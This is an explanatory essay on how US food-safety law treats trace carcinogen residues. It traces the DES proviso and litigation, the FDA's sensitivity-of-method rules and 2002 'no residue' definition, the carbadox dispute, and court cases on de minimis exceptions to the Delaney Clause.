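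These experiments also showed that "no residue" had in practice meant a very small residue. The amount of a drug in an animal falls quickly at first and then more slowly, without reaching zero on any particular day. The FDA had chosen a seven-day withdrawal period because by then almost all residues would be below 2 ppb, an amount it once considered safe. In the first experiment, the average in the liver fell by about two-thirds between the seventh and tenth days. At that rate, with a test four times as sensitive, farmers would have to wait about four days longer, but this estimate rests on only four steers. Waiting helped less with implants, because some pellets had not fully dissolved after 120 days.

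### Residues that did not count

The FDA withdrew its approval of DES in feed in August 1972. It withdrew its approval of the implants in April 1973, eleven days after receiving the results of the 120-day experiment. Both times it said it saw no public health hazard, and it let farmers sell cattle already given the drug.

The manufacturers sued, and in January 1974 a federal appeals court reversed both orders, the one on implants in *Hess & Clark* and the one on feed in *Chemetron*. Judge Leventhal's opinion on the implants, in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (1974), first addresses the lack of a hearing. The manufacturers had a right to one unless there was an emergency or no fact was in dispute. The FDA had banned the implants the same day it released the results, on the ground that the manufacturers had not contested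 the evidence. They had been given no chance to do so, and Leventhal called the procedure "palpably impermissible".

He then concluded that the Delaney Clause was "plainly inapplicable", whatever the residues consisted of. The proviso refers to residues found by approved methods, and the FDA had not approved the radioactive technique.

The FDA could also withdraw a drug if new evidence, including evidence from new kinds of test, meant that the drug was no longer "shown to be safe". But finding a residue was not enough for this either, because the agency first had to produce some evidence that the residue might be harmful in the amounts present. The manufacturers had to prove the drug safe only after the agency had done so.

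A liver with 0.1 ppb of DES therefore counted as free of residue under the Delaney Clause, but the same 0.1 ppb could be evidence against the drug under the general safety provision. DES went back on sale. To apply the Clause, the FDA had to approve a more sensitive test or revoke its approval of the old one. It proposed the revocation in March 1974.

### Revoking the test

The manufacturers got their hearing, and in September 1978 the administrative law judge ruled that DES must come off the market because it had not been shown to be safe. He also ruled that the Delaney Clause did not apply, since no one had reported finding a residue with the approved method. He thought the method was inadequate but had no authority to revoke it.

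FDA Commissioner Donald Kennedy did have that authority. On June 29, 1979, he revoked the method and rejected the manufacturers' proposed replacement. With no approved method, he could not determine that an approved method would detect no residue, so the proviso no longer protected DES and the Delaney Clause required a ban.

The manufacturers said this meant an official had repealed the proviso. In their view, the exception lasted until an approved test found a residue, so without an approved test it continued however much DES the meat contained. Kennedy replied that the law required an affirmative finding that there was no residue, and that the company had to supply the test needed to make that finding, as Flemming had written in 1960. Kennedy's reading is more convincing, because under the manufacturers' reading a company would be safest with no test. But his reading left the FDA with a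 great deal of power. A Commissioner could have used it to ban a drug each time chemists built a better instrument, which Flemming had promised not to do.

Kennedy gave three reasons for revoking the method:

- Cattle turn DES into other compounds, and nobody knew which of these were dangerous or whether the test would detect them.
- Nobody had shown that amounts just below 2 ppb were safe.
- The test took too long to be of use to inspectors.

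Only the second reason concerns sensitivity, and it is about risk. The manufacturers offered a more modern replacement, gas chromatography combined with mass spectrometry, but Kennedy rejected it, partly because it also went no lower than 2 ppb. When they accused him of a "never-ending search", he answered with Flemming's other phrase, the "rule of reason". He argued that a test had to be sensitive enough to protect people from cancer, and that nobody had shown that this one was.

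Kennedy weakened his position by never saying how sensitive a test would have to be, which left the manufacturers without a target. FDA witnesses had calculated that 1 ppt of DES in the diet would cause no more than one cancer in a million people. Kennedy refused to rely on this figure because it left out the other compounds that cattle make from DES, so the true safe level might be lower. He knew of no method that could measure even 1 ppt.

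The FDA's own staff had suggested a less drastic approach. They would have kept the approved method and treated its detection limit, 2 ppb, like a legal tolerance. If another test found more than 2 ppb in meat, that would show the approved test would also have found a residue, and the Delaney Clause would apply. This rule would not have become stricter as detection methods improved. Kennedy saw no need to decide whether the law allowed it.

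The manufacturers appealed again and lost in November 1980. The court found substantial evidence for the Commissioner's conclusions, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Rhone-Poulenc, Inc., Hess & Clark Division v. Food and Drug Administration* (1981). The Office of Legal Counsel later noted that the court did not decide whether the lack of an approved test was reason enough for a ban.

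### How dangerous were the residues?

Kennedy stressed how many people ate the meat. American farmers sent over 25 million DES-treated cattle to slaughter in 1975. He also pointed out that 100 grams of liver at 2 ppb contains 450 trillion molecules of DES, and a cancer expert had testified that no data showed any amount above a single molecule to be harmless.

The number is correct but a poor guide to the danger. The same piece of liver contains 0.2 micrograms of DES. Doctors once prescribed DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters later developed a rare cancer of the genital tract. A registry described in the Federal Register (1979) contained 302 cases of this cancer, and in 154 of them the mother had taken DES. The lowest recorded dose was 1.5 mg a day, which is 7,500 times the amount in the liver. This doesn't show that the liver is safe, because a much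 smaller dose could still carry some risk, though a much smaller one.

Animal experiments left the same gap. In a study published in 1964, researchers fed DES to a strain of mice prone to breast cancer. Tumours appeared in 33% of the untreated females and 48% of those whose feed contained 6.25 ppb, the lowest dose. The share was 43% at 12.5 and 25 ppb, which was not a statistically significant increase, and the effect was clear from 50 ppb upwards. The manufacturers dismissed the 6.25 ppb result as a fluke and concluded that some dose below 50 ppb was harmless. Kennedy didn't rely on the 6.25 ppb result either, but he thought the study was too small to show that any dose was harmless.

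The manufacturers also argued that small amounts of DES should be harmless because the human body makes its own estrogen. In their theory, estrogens cause cancer only above their normal level, which traces of DES in meat would hardly raise. This theory holds only if DES behaves just like natural estrogen, and Kennedy listed several differences. A protein in human blood binds natural estrogen tightly but does not bind DES, the body breaks DES down into different compounds, and some evidence suggested that DES could damage DNA. He admitted that this evidence was ambiguous. It cast doubt on the theory without disproving it, but the law put the burden of proof on the manufacturers.

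Estimates of the risk varied widely. In 1974 the biochemist Thomas Jukes calculated that beef from implanted cattle would cause one cancer in the United States every 2,500 years. Suppose, generously, that beef liver made up 1% of everyone's diet and that all of it contained 0.1 ppb. The whole diet would then contain 1 ppt, which was the FDA witnesses' figure, and their calculation would allow for up to 220 cancers over the lifetimes of 220 million Americans. That is about three a year, several thousand times Jukes's estimate. Jukes had started from the drug's effects in people, whereas the FDA witnesses had started from cancer-prone mice and used assumptions that the manufacturers considered far too cautious. Kennedy said only that the number of cancers was significant but could not be quantified.

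Most of the DES the tests found was in the liver, so one compromise would have been to throw the livers away. Kennedy (1979) ruled this out because nobody had shown that the rest of the meat was safe.

Fox wanted to base limits on the amount that does no harm (a "biological" zero) instead of the amount that chemists can detect (a "chemical" zero). He had reason to complain, because for another animal drug, furazolidone, the FDA had required a test that could detect 1 or 2 ppm in 1958, 0.1 ppm in 1960 and 2 ppb by 1974.

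But someone has to find the biological zero first, and ordinary animal experiments can't do that for a carcinogen. A substance that gave cancer to one person in 10,000 would cause about 22,000 cases in the American population of the time, but probably none in a test on 100 mice at the same dose. The FDA's alternative was to choose a risk small enough to accept, calculate the amount of the drug that would pose that risk, and require a test that could detect that amount. By 1979 the agency was drafting rules to do this.

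## Defining "no residue" by cancer risk: the FDA's sensitivity-of-method rules

In December 1987, the FDA issued the rules it had been drafting, known as the sensitivity-of-method (SOM) rules. A company that wants to sell a carcinogenic animal drug must supply a test that can detect the amount of residue at which the FDA calculates the cancer risk to be insignificant, but it doesn't have to supply a more sensitive test.

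Under this scheme, a drug doesn't become illegal just because a new instrument can detect much smaller residues. But the scheme poses a legal difficulty, because the DES proviso allows a carcinogenic drug only if an approved test finds "no residue" in the food, whereas the FDA's calculation sets an amount of residue that the agency will accept.

### From a cancer study to an approved test

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (2026) sets out the steps. The FDA first decides whether a compound needs long-term cancer tests in animals. If it does, the company tests the compound and whichever of its breakdown products the agency selects. Suppose a company wants to sell a drug for pigs, and both the drug and one of its breakdown products cause tumours in rats.

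For each of the two compounds, the FDA calculates the concentration in the rats' diet that corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 1 million. The lower of the two is S_o. The agency assumes that the same concentration in the whole human diet would cause no significant increase in risk. Suppose the breakdown product is the more potent compound and causes tumours in up to 10% of rats when their feed contains 10,000 ppb of it. If risk is proportional to dose, a risk of 1 in 1 million corresponds to a hundred-thousandth of that concentration, so S_o is 0.1 ppb.

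Pork is only part of the diet, so it can contain more than 0.1 ppb without raising the diet's average above that level. The FDA therefore calculates a separate limit, S_m, for each tissue. Judging from its published figures for the pig drug carbadox, it multiplies S_o by 5 for muscle, 15 for liver and 30 for kidney or fat. For someone who eats 1.5 kilograms of food a day, these multipliers assume 300 grams of muscle, 100 grams of liver or 50 grams of kidney or fat. The invented drug's limits are 0.5 ppb in muscle, 1.5 ppb in liver and 3 ppb in kidney and fat. Each limit uses up the whole daily allowance, so a person who ate all four tissues in these amounts at their limits would take in four times the allowance. In practice, the tissues rarely reach their limits on the same day.

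These limits apply to the "residue of carcinogenic concern", everything the drug leaves behind except compounds the FDA has judged not to pose a cancer risk. An unidentified compound counts as carcinogenic. The company measures how this residue declines in each tissue after the last dose. Suppose it starts at 48 ppb in liver and halves every five days. It reaches 1.5 ppb on day 25, when the other tissues are already below their limits. The FDA would then choose liver as the target tissue, the one inspectors test.

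Inspectors can measure a single "marker residue" in the liver instead of every carcinogenic compound. The marker may itself be harmless, provided that its concentration has a known relationship to that of the carcinogenic residue. Suppose that the invented drug leaves a harmless breakdown product that is always four times as concentrated as the residue of concern. When the residue of concern is at its limit of 1.5 ppb, the marker is at 6 ppb, which is R_m. The official test must have a limit of detection at or below R_m, so a test that can detect 2 ppb of the marker qualifies. The Commissioner may waive any of the requirements except those for the test.

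The last step is setting the withdrawal period. Under the 1987 version of the rules, farmers had to stop giving the drug long enough before slaughter for the residue to fall to its limit, which takes 25 days in this example. A liver from a pig slaughtered on day 26 would contain about 5 ppb of the marker. The official test would detect it, but the FDA would still class the liver as having "no residue".

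### Choosing the risk and the curve

Directly observing a cancer risk of 1 in 1 million would take millions of rats, so scientists give a few hundred rats doses high enough to cause many tumours. They then assume a shape for the curve relating dose to risk between those doses and zero. The FDA changed both the accepted risk and the assumed curve while it was writing the rules.

In 1973, the FDA first proposed accepting a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million. It used a method devised by Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute, who assumed that the dose needed to cause cancer varies from animal to animal and that the logarithms of these doses follow a bell-shaped curve. Each standard deviation on the curve represents a tenfold change in dose. In its 1977 version, the FDA kept this method but raised the accepted risk to 1 in 1 million. In 1979 it proposed using a straight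 line instead, as in the worked example, and kept the risk at 1 in 1 million.

On a bell-shaped curve, 10% of animals lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average and one in a million lies more than 4.75 below it. The difference is 3.47 standard deviations, so the dose has to fall by a factor of 10^3.47, or about 3,000.

| Version | Accepted lifetime risk | Curve | Permitted dose, compared with the dose that gives 10% of animals cancer |
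|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1 in 100 million | Bell-shaped | about 21,000 times smaller |
| 1977 | 1 in 1 million | Bell-shaped | about 3,000 times smaller |
| 1979 | 1 in 1 million | Straight line | 100,000 times smaller |

The 1979 proposal accepted a cancer risk a hundred times higher than the 1973 proposal did, but in this example it would have permitted only about a fifth as much of the drug.

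The main scientific weakness of the rules is that, at the same accepted risk, the two curves give permitted amounts that differ by a factor of more than 30, and ordinary rat studies can't show which curve is right at such low doses. The FDA's other assumptions are mostly cautious. For example, it applies the figure for the most potent compound to the whole residue, and it assumes that people eat the meat every day of their lives. But it also assumes that people are no more sensitive than the test animals, which may be false for some drugs. The figure of 1 in 1 million is therefore more useful for holding drugs to a common standard than for predicting how many people will get cancer. The current rules don't name a curve, and a company can propose a different procedure if it explains why the usual one doesn't suit its drug.

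According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the FDA once held that it should generally adopt the best available test. But its 1987 rules require only a test sensitive enough to detect the calculated amount.

### The Justice Department's three answers

In December 1994 the general counsels of the Environmental Protection Agency and the FDA's parent department asked the Justice Department whether the FDA's approach was lawful. Two federal appeals courts had already refused to read an exception for trivial risks into the Delaney Clause, in *Public Citizen v. Young* and *Les v. Reilly*. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel replied in October 1995, and two of its three answers supported the FDA.

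The agency could reject a test too insensitive to detect a risky amount, even if the drug then had no approved test and was therefore banned. The law requires a company to show that its product is safe, and a test that could miss a dangerous residue can't show that. One objection was that the two court decisions seemed to prevent officials from considering the size of a risk. The Office replied that the agencies in those cases had cited a small risk to avoid applying the ban, while the FDA would be using risk to reject a test, which brings the ban into force.

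The FDA also didn't have to replace an approved test whenever a more sensitive one appeared. The proviso doesn't specify how the agency should choose a test or when it should revise its choice. In his 1960 letter to Congress, Arthur Flemming had also assumed that officials would sometimes keep an approved test when they could have required a better one. The Office thought the most obvious reason to do so was that the existing test could already detect any significant risk.

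But if the approved test detected a residue, the FDA could not treat it as "no residue", however small the risk. The Office gave the words their ordinary meaning. It saw no difference between accepting a detected residue and setting a "safe tolerance" for a carcinogen. Flemming had told Congress that he had no scientific basis for setting such a tolerance.

The best argument on the other side was that "no residue" can't have its ordinary meaning, because no test can prove that meat is free of every molecule of a drug. If the phrase is ambiguous, the FDA may interpret it in any reasonable way. The Office answered that the proviso requires only that an approved test find no residue, which can happen even when the meat contains a trace. This is a convincing reading of the text, but it makes the result depend on the choice of test. In a footnote, the Office conceded that the FDA could reach much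 the same outcome by approving a test that detected residues down to the level of insignificant risk "but no further".

### The 2002 definition

Seven years later, the FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) changed the rules. "No residue" now means the marker is below the approved test's limit of detection. The risk calculation remains, but its purpose is to decide whether a test is sensitive enough to approve. Nobody commented on the proposal. The FDA expected the change to cost companies very little extra, though it thought some drugs might need longer withdrawal periods.

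The invented drug's marker halves every five days, reaching 6 ppb on day 25. Under the 2002 definition, farmers have to wait longer, until the official test can no longer detect the marker.

| Limit of detection of the approved test | Withdrawal period, 1987 definition | Withdrawal period, 2002 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 6 ppb | 25 days | 25 days |
| 2 ppb | 25 days | 33 days |
| 0.6 ppb | 25 days | 42 days |
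| 0.06 ppb | 25 days | 58 days |

Every test in the table qualifies, and the calculated risk on day 25 is the same for all of them. Yet a company that submits the most sensitive test has to ask farmers to wait more than a month longer than one that submits the least sensitive. The 2002 definition therefore gives companies a reason to avoid more sensitive tests.

They can't always avoid the extra wait. The FDA explained that a test must be able to both detect the marker at R_m and measure it reliably there. On Currie's simple assumptions, a test that can barely measure 6 ppb reliably can detect about 2 ppb, and waiting for the residue to fall to that level adds eight days. The agency also declined to prescribe how to calculate the limit of detection, and for this drug, doubling the limit would shorten the wait by five days.

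So the change had some substance, but it didn't bring back the vanishing zero, because the standard becomes stricter only if the FDA approves a more sensitive test. The 1995 opinion leaves that approval to the agency's judgement.

Critics can object that the FDA has written a tolerance into a ban. This was clearly true of the 1987 definition, under which inspectors could find a carcinogen in meat and still pass it. Since 2002 any detection by the official test has counted as a residue, but officials still choose the test by calculating how much residue they will accept. The best defence is that the proviso has always let through whatever the approved test missed. For DES that was anything below 2 ppb, an amount that nobody had shown to be safe. If the law is going to tolerate some undetected residue, it is better to calculate the amount, even roughly, than to let it depend on the limits of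 the available test.

### Carbadox

For carbadox, an antimicrobial that farmers mix into pig feed, a step needed to relate test results to cancer risk is missing. The FDA approved the drug in 1972 to promote growth and control swine dysentery and other gut infections. Carbadox and one of its breakdown products, desoxycarbadox (DCBX), cause cancer in rats and mice. According to the FDA (2023), DCBX is the most potent of the carcinogenic compounds the company tested. The agency used it to calculate an S_o of 0.061 ppb and a limit of 0.915 ppb in liver.

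In January 1998 the FDA's Center for Veterinary Medicine approved a test that measured a different breakdown product, quinoxaline-2-carboxylic acid (QCA), which it considered harmless. Meat could contain up to 30 ppb of QCA. The Center didn't require the company to show how much carcinogenic residue would remain when QCA was at that level, so it never calculated an R_m. It believed that the carcinogenic compounds disappeared within 72 hours of the last dose, whereas QCA lasted much longer. Later that year the Center shortened the withdrawal period from 70 days to 42.

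The 72-hour figure was wrong. In 2003 an international expert committee received company data showing that DCBX was still measurable at 15 days, in the study's last samples. Under a ban on any detectable trace, this finding might have ended the drug's approval. Under the SOM rules, it raised the question of how QCA related to the carcinogenic residue, which the Center had skipped in 1998. In 2005 the Center told the company that it needed data on this point, and the two sides discussed the matter for a decade.

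On November 7, 2023, the FDA revoked the test because that relationship was still unknown. The same day, it published its *Proposal to Withdraw Approval of New Animal Drug Applications for Carbadox*, which covered all three approved uses and offered the manufacturer, Phibro Animal Health, an opportunity to request a hearing. With DES, the agency had held the withdrawal hearing without first revoking the test. The case against carbadox relies only on the Delaney Clause, whereas the DES ban also relied on the general safety provision.

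Phibro and the FDA disagree mainly about what the residue in pig liver consists of. In the data behind the 1998 approval, pig livers contained 13.3 ppb of drug residue 70 days after the last dose. QCA made up 9.9% of this. The FDA subtracted it, which left 11.98 ppb, about 13 times the limit of 0.915 ppb. In 1998 the agency had decided that the residue it couldn't extract from the tissue was related to QCA and harmless. It now counted as carcinogenic any residue that it had not specifically cleared, as its rules require. The 11.98 ppb is therefore an upper limit on the amount of carcinogenic residue, and the true amount may be much smaller.

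Phibro says that DCBX is the only carcinogenic residue that matters. Its expert estimated that DCBX falls to 0.915 ppb after about 23 days, well within the 42-day withdrawal period, and that QCA is then about 28.5 ppb. The FDA pointed out that 28.5 ppb is below the permitted 30 ppb of QCA, so even on Phibro's figures a liver could pass the test with too much DCBX in it. Phibro replied that the 42-day period provided a margin of safety. That is a fair point about pigs whose owners follow the label, but inspectors can't tell from a liver sample when the pig last ate the drug.

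A 2022 study weakened Phibro's case by identifying six other breakdown products, which the company called short-lived. The study didn't settle the matter, because its method could not detect anything below 20 ppb, more than 20 times the limit in liver.

Phibro also offered to measure DCBX directly with a Canadian test that can detect 0.015 ppb. If DCBX were the only carcinogenic residue, pigs would have met the 1987 definition after about 23 days. Under the 2002 definition, which still applies, the Canadian test would lengthen the wait to about 75 days, because it can detect DCBX until then. A less sensitive test, able to detect DCBX only down to 0.9 ppb, would also qualify and would shorten the wait to about 23 days. The FDA rejected the proposal because nobody had shown how DCBX related to the rest of the residue.

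Even if extrapolating from high doses had led the FDA to overestimate the potency of DCBX tenfold, the corrected limit in liver would be 9.15 ppb, and 11.98 ppb would still exceed it. Switching from a straight line to Mantel and Bryan's curve could raise the limit 30-fold, to about 27 ppb, and change the verdict. But the quickest way to resolve the dispute would be to identify the compounds that remain in the liver.

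Phibro also argued that nobody had linked carbadox to a single case of cancer in more than 50 years of use. This is weak evidence of safety. If the drug gave every American a lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million, it would cause four or five cancers a year, which nobody could pick out from the roughly two million diagnosed annually. Farm groups were concerned about losing the drug, which a survey of veterinarians estimated would make 53.5 million more pigs ill each year and cost producers $5.3 billion over a decade. Other commenters told the FDA that the diseases were rare and that farmers in countries without carbadox managed them. The FDA considered all of this irrelevant to whether the test met its rules. That is correct under the Delaney Clause, which doesn't let the agency weigh a drug's benefits against its risk of cancer.

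### A drug on sale without an official test

Phibro sued in early 2024. In its complaint, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *From the Porcine to the Ridiculous*, the company accused the FDA of taking "shortcuts" by revoking the test without an evidentiary hearing. Phibro had requested a hearing after the FDA's 2016 proposal to withdraw the drug. The Center's director at the time recommended granting most of that request, but the FDA never held the hearing and dropped the proposal in 2020. The agency held a public meeting in 2022, but Phibro did not consider it a substitute. The FDA maintained that the law requires it to offer a hearing before withdrawing a drug, but not before revoking a test.

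The FDA had yet to rule on Phibro's latest request for a hearing, so Judge Bates (2024) dismissed *Phibro Animal Health Corporation v. Califf et al* as premature in October 2024 without deciding who was right. He noted that the company could lawfully sell carbadox until the agency withdrew its approvals. If it does, Phibro will have to take its challenge to an appeals court.

In November 2025 carbadox was still on the market and the hearing request was still pending. In Consumer Federation of America's *Immediately Withdraw Approval of Carbadox* (2025), twenty advocacy groups asked the FDA's Commissioner, Martin Makary, to refuse the hearing and ban the drug. They wrote that the FDA had "knowingly allowed" a significant increase in consumers' cancer risk. This goes further than the agency's finding that it couldn't rule out such an increase. The groups had better support for their complaint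 that carbadox had stayed on sale for nearly two years with no approved test for its residues.

The Commissioner or a delegate makes the decision on a hearing. The White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination for Commissioner in November 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*).

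## Whether a ban has an exception for trifling amounts

For animal drugs, the DES proviso lets the FDA choose the official test, and the agency can allow tiny risks by approving a test just sensitive enough to detect larger ones. The Delaney Clause provides no such test for packaging, colours or other additives, so officials who wanted to exempt trifling amounts had to argue that the ban contained an unwritten exception.

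Lawyers call an exception for trifling amounts a de minimis exception, after the Latin maxim *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with trifles"). An agency can argue that food contains so little of a substance that the substance doesn't count as present, so the ban never applies. Or it can accept that the substance is present but argue that the risk is too small to count as a danger. US courts have allowed the first argument, within limits, but have refused to accept the second as an exception to the Delaney Clause.

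### A bottle that seemed to release nothing

The first argument was about the acrylonitrile drinks bottles. Manufacturers made the plastic by linking acrylonitrile molecules into chains, but some molecules stayed loose in the bottle wall and could pass into the drink. In 1975 the FDA allowed up to 80 ppm of loose acrylonitrile in the wall and 300 ppb in the drink. In 1977, after animal tests showed harmful effects, it moved to ban the bottles.

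At the hearing the manufacturers presented a new bottle with only 3.3 ppm of acrylonitrile in the wall. A test that could detect 10 ppb found none in the liquid. FDA Commissioner Donald Kennedy still classed the plastic as a food additive, which meant that the manufacturers had to prove it safe. In *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described two possible grounds for this decision and complained that Kennedy had not made clear which he was using.

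Kennedy's first reason was the physics of diffusion. Any two substances in contact mix to some extent, so some acrylonitrile had to enter the drink. His second was a projection from older bottles, which had released measurable amounts. He assumed that the amount released was roughly proportional to the amount in the bottle wall. If a bottle with 33 ppm released 20 ppb, for example, one with 3.3 ppm should release about 2 ppb, too little for the test to detect.

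Judge Leventhal, who had also written the 1974 opinion on DES implants, held that diffusion alone was not enough. Every container touches its contents, so on that reasoning the material of every container would be a food additive. The FDA had to show "with a fair degree of confidence" that more than an insignificant amount of a substance entered the food. It didn't have to detect the substance in the food if it could make "a meaningful projection from reliable data".

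The FDA had calculated that a bottle with 3.7 ppm of acrylonitrile in its wall would release 14 ppb over 90 days at 120°F, and 26 ppb over 30 days at 150°F. The existing test could detect either amount, so the judges also asked whether anyone had checked Kennedy's projection by running the experiment. The judges learned from the replies that chemists could now detect acrylonitrile at 0.1 ppb, a hundredth of the previous limit. After seeing the new data, the manufacturers stopped denying that the 3.3 ppm bottle released some acrylonitrile. But Monsanto's expert argued that a bottle with less than 0.1 ppm would release none, because the plastic would hold the last molecules too tightly.

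The court accepted that the 3.3 ppm bottle met the definition of a food additive and sent the case back so that the FDA could reconsider its ban on all such bottles. It also told the Commissioner that he could decline to treat a substance as an additive if the amount was too small to raise any health concern. Manufacturers had no right to this exception. The Commissioner had to give reasons for granting it, but the courts were unlikely to overturn a refusal unless he had acted in bad faith.

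Under *Monsanto*, a substance can count as an additive even if the amount in the food is harmless, but the Commissioner has to consider health before deciding that an amount is negligible. That is sensible, because 1 ppb of one chemical may be much more harmful than 1 ppb of another.

### Half a part per billion in the diet

In a petition to the FDA, the plastics industry proposed a simpler rule that would exempt packaging chemicals if a test sensitive to at least 50 ppb didn't detect them in food, unless there was evidence of a significant risk. The FDA eventually chose a limit based on how much of the chemical people would eat. Its *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) exempts a packaging chemical from the usual approval process if the chemical makes up no more than 0.5 ppb of the diet. For someone who consumes 3 kilograms of food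 and drink a day, that is 1.5 micrograms a day.

Most of these chemicals had never been tested for carcinogenicity, so the agency asked how dangerous one would be if it later turned out to cause cancer. For 477 known carcinogens, it compared the daily doses that gave cancer to half of the test animals. The potencies formed a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, and most of the 477 would pose a lifetime risk below 1 in 1 million at 0.5 ppb of the diet.

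If risk is proportional to dose, a chemical that gives half of rats cancer at 12.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day would just meet that standard. A dose 500,000 times smaller would carry a risk of 1 in 1 million. For a 60-kilogram person, that is 1.5 micrograms a day, exactly the FDA's limit. A chemical ten times as potent would carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 at the same dose. The FDA relied on the very low probability that an untested chemical would both cause cancer and be far more potent than the typical carcinogen.

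Other kinds of harm seemed less worrying. In two-year feeding studies of 220 chemicals, only five had toxic effects below 1,000 ppb, and none did below 100 ppb. Eight commenters called the 0.5 ppb limit too strict, but the agency noted that none had supplied data to support a significantly higher one.

When a test finds none of the chemical, the FDA uses the test's detection limit to estimate how much of it people eat, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Threshold of regulation for substances used in food-contact articles* (2013). Suppose food in a new wrapper makes up a fifth of the diet, and a test with a limit of 10 ppb finds none of the chemical. If the agency assumes the food contains the full 10 ppb, the estimate for the whole diet is 2 ppb, and the wrapper fails. If a test with a limit of 1 ppb also finds nothing, the estimate falls to 0.2 ppb, and the wrapper passes. A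 more sensitive test therefore helps the company here, whereas under the 2002 definition of "no residue" using one can penalise the maker of an animal drug.

The exemption excludes additives put directly into food, because their makers intend them to have an effect there. It also excludes known carcinogens, because the FDA concluded that the Delaney Clause required this. A known carcinogen, even a weak one, therefore can't qualify at a thousandth of the 0.5 ppb allowed for an untested chemical. This gives a manufacturer little reason to run a cancer test that the law doesn't require, although the FDA can withdraw an exemption if someone else finds a danger.

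A recent US case about food labels also depended on whether something undetectable counts as present. The Department of Agriculture had excluded foods from its definition of "bioengineered" if nobody could detect modified genetic material in them. In March 2026 a federal court in California, following an appeals court's opinion, held that this exclusion was arbitrary. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the court later struck it down, effective January 1, 2028. The dispute concerned information for shoppers, so the court did not have to decide how much was safe.

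### Two dyes with tiny risks

The second argument, that a risk can be too small to matter, reached the courts over two cosmetic dyes. Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Colours have their own Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1960 with almost the same wording as the one for food additives. In August 1986 the FDA nevertheless approved both dyes for cosmetics applied to the outside of the body. A panel of government scientists had estimated a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one.

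The FDA admitted that a literal reading of the Clause would forbid this, but it claimed an "inherent authority" to disregard trivial risks. It proposed a general dividing line of 1 in 1 million, the figure it was also adopting for animal drugs. The consumer group Public Citizen sued.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (D.C. Circuit, 1987), Judge Williams assumed that the estimates were right and agreed that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut with the permitted amount of aflatoxin (a poison made by mould) every 250 days would carry a lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million. The red dye posed a ninth of that risk and the orange dye one 19,000th. The court still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance".

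Its argument began with a presumption in the agency's favour. Leventhal had written in an earlier air pollution case that agencies could usually make exceptions for trifles unless Congress had been "extraordinarily rigid". Williams therefore had to decide whether the Delaney Clause was that rigid, and he relied on two kinds of evidence.

The first was the text of the law, under which a colour that the FDA finds to cause cancer in people or animals "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed". The general safety provision beside it requires the agency to weigh several factors, including how much of the colour people are likely to consume. Congress therefore knew how to leave room for judgement, and it did so for every danger except cancer.

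The second was the history of the 1960 law. Some scientists had asked the House committee to let officials permit a tiny amount of a carcinogen if experts thought it was probably harmless. The committee rejected this and similar proposals because they would weaken the Clause. Its report quoted Arthur Flemming's testimony that nobody knew a safe dose, and his promise to return to Congress if scientists ever found one.

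The FDA replied that the 1960 debate had been about thresholds, doses below which a carcinogen has no effect, whereas it was claiming only that the dyes' risk was extremely small. Williams thought this weakened the agency's position, because a Congress that refused to permit doses thought to carry no risk would hardly have permitted doses that carried some. The FDA could fairly answer that scientists had learned to estimate such risks since 1960. But Flemming had promised that Congress would decide what to do about such advances, and on this point the history clearly supports the court.

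After Public Citizen sued, the FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art that meant more than causing tumours in laboratory animals. The court rejected this too, because high-dose animal tests were already standard in 1960 and the FDA itself had originally concluded that the dyes induced cancer.

An exception for trivial risks would also have left the Clause with little effect. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, a 1985 Cato Institute article on the FDA's change of policy, called the result "a redundant appendage" to the general food safety requirements. Those requirements already keep out substances that the FDA can't find safe, so the Clause matters mainly for carcinogens whose risk the agency would otherwise accept.

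Industry warned against applying the same logic to food. It said that the number of substances known to cause cancer in animals had passed 500 between 1958 and 1978, and that the list now included vitamins C and D. The court answered that the definition of a food additive excludes substances that experts generally recognise as safe, an exemption that colours don't have. It added that Congress would surely step in before anyone banned essential foods.

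*Monsanto* didn't help the FDA either, because it was about whether a substance was an additive at all, and nothing in the opinion suggested that acrylonitrile caused cancer. The cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling against the FDA. The Justice Department opposed the request in its brief, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen*, and the Court declined in 1988.

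### A ban that may increase the danger

Williams's reluctance came partly from a problem that nobody seems to have pointed out to Congress in 1960. The law doesn't require zero risk from colours that are toxic but not carcinogenic. A manufacturer who can't use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to a toxic one with a risk of 1 in 10 million. The ban would then have doubled the risk to customers, which Williams called "a clear loss for safety".

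His figures were hypothetical. Whether a ban does harm depends on what replaces the banned substance. A cosmetics company might choose a safer dye or sell a paler lipstick. Members of Congress had stressed in 1960 that people could manage without particular colours, and Delaney said colours had no value except "eye appeal". The objection is stronger when the product does something people need and the alternatives are worse.

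### Judging the impurity separately

An earlier case had allowed the FDA to accept a carcinogen by treating it as an impurity. The carcinogen was p-toluidine, which manufacturers use to make the dye Green No. 6. Chemists found 393 ppm of it in that dye. Because Green No. 5 contains a little Green No. 6, it also contains traces of p-toluidine.

The FDA tested Green No. 5 as a whole and found that it did not cause cancer in animals. It concluded that the Delaney Clause didn't apply and assessed the p-toluidine in the dye under the general safety provision, which permits a judgement about risk. This approach became known as the constituents policy. People would take in up to 50 nanograms of p-toluidine a day from the dye, and the agency calculated the maximum lifetime cancer risk as 1 in 30 million by one method and 1 in 300 million by another.

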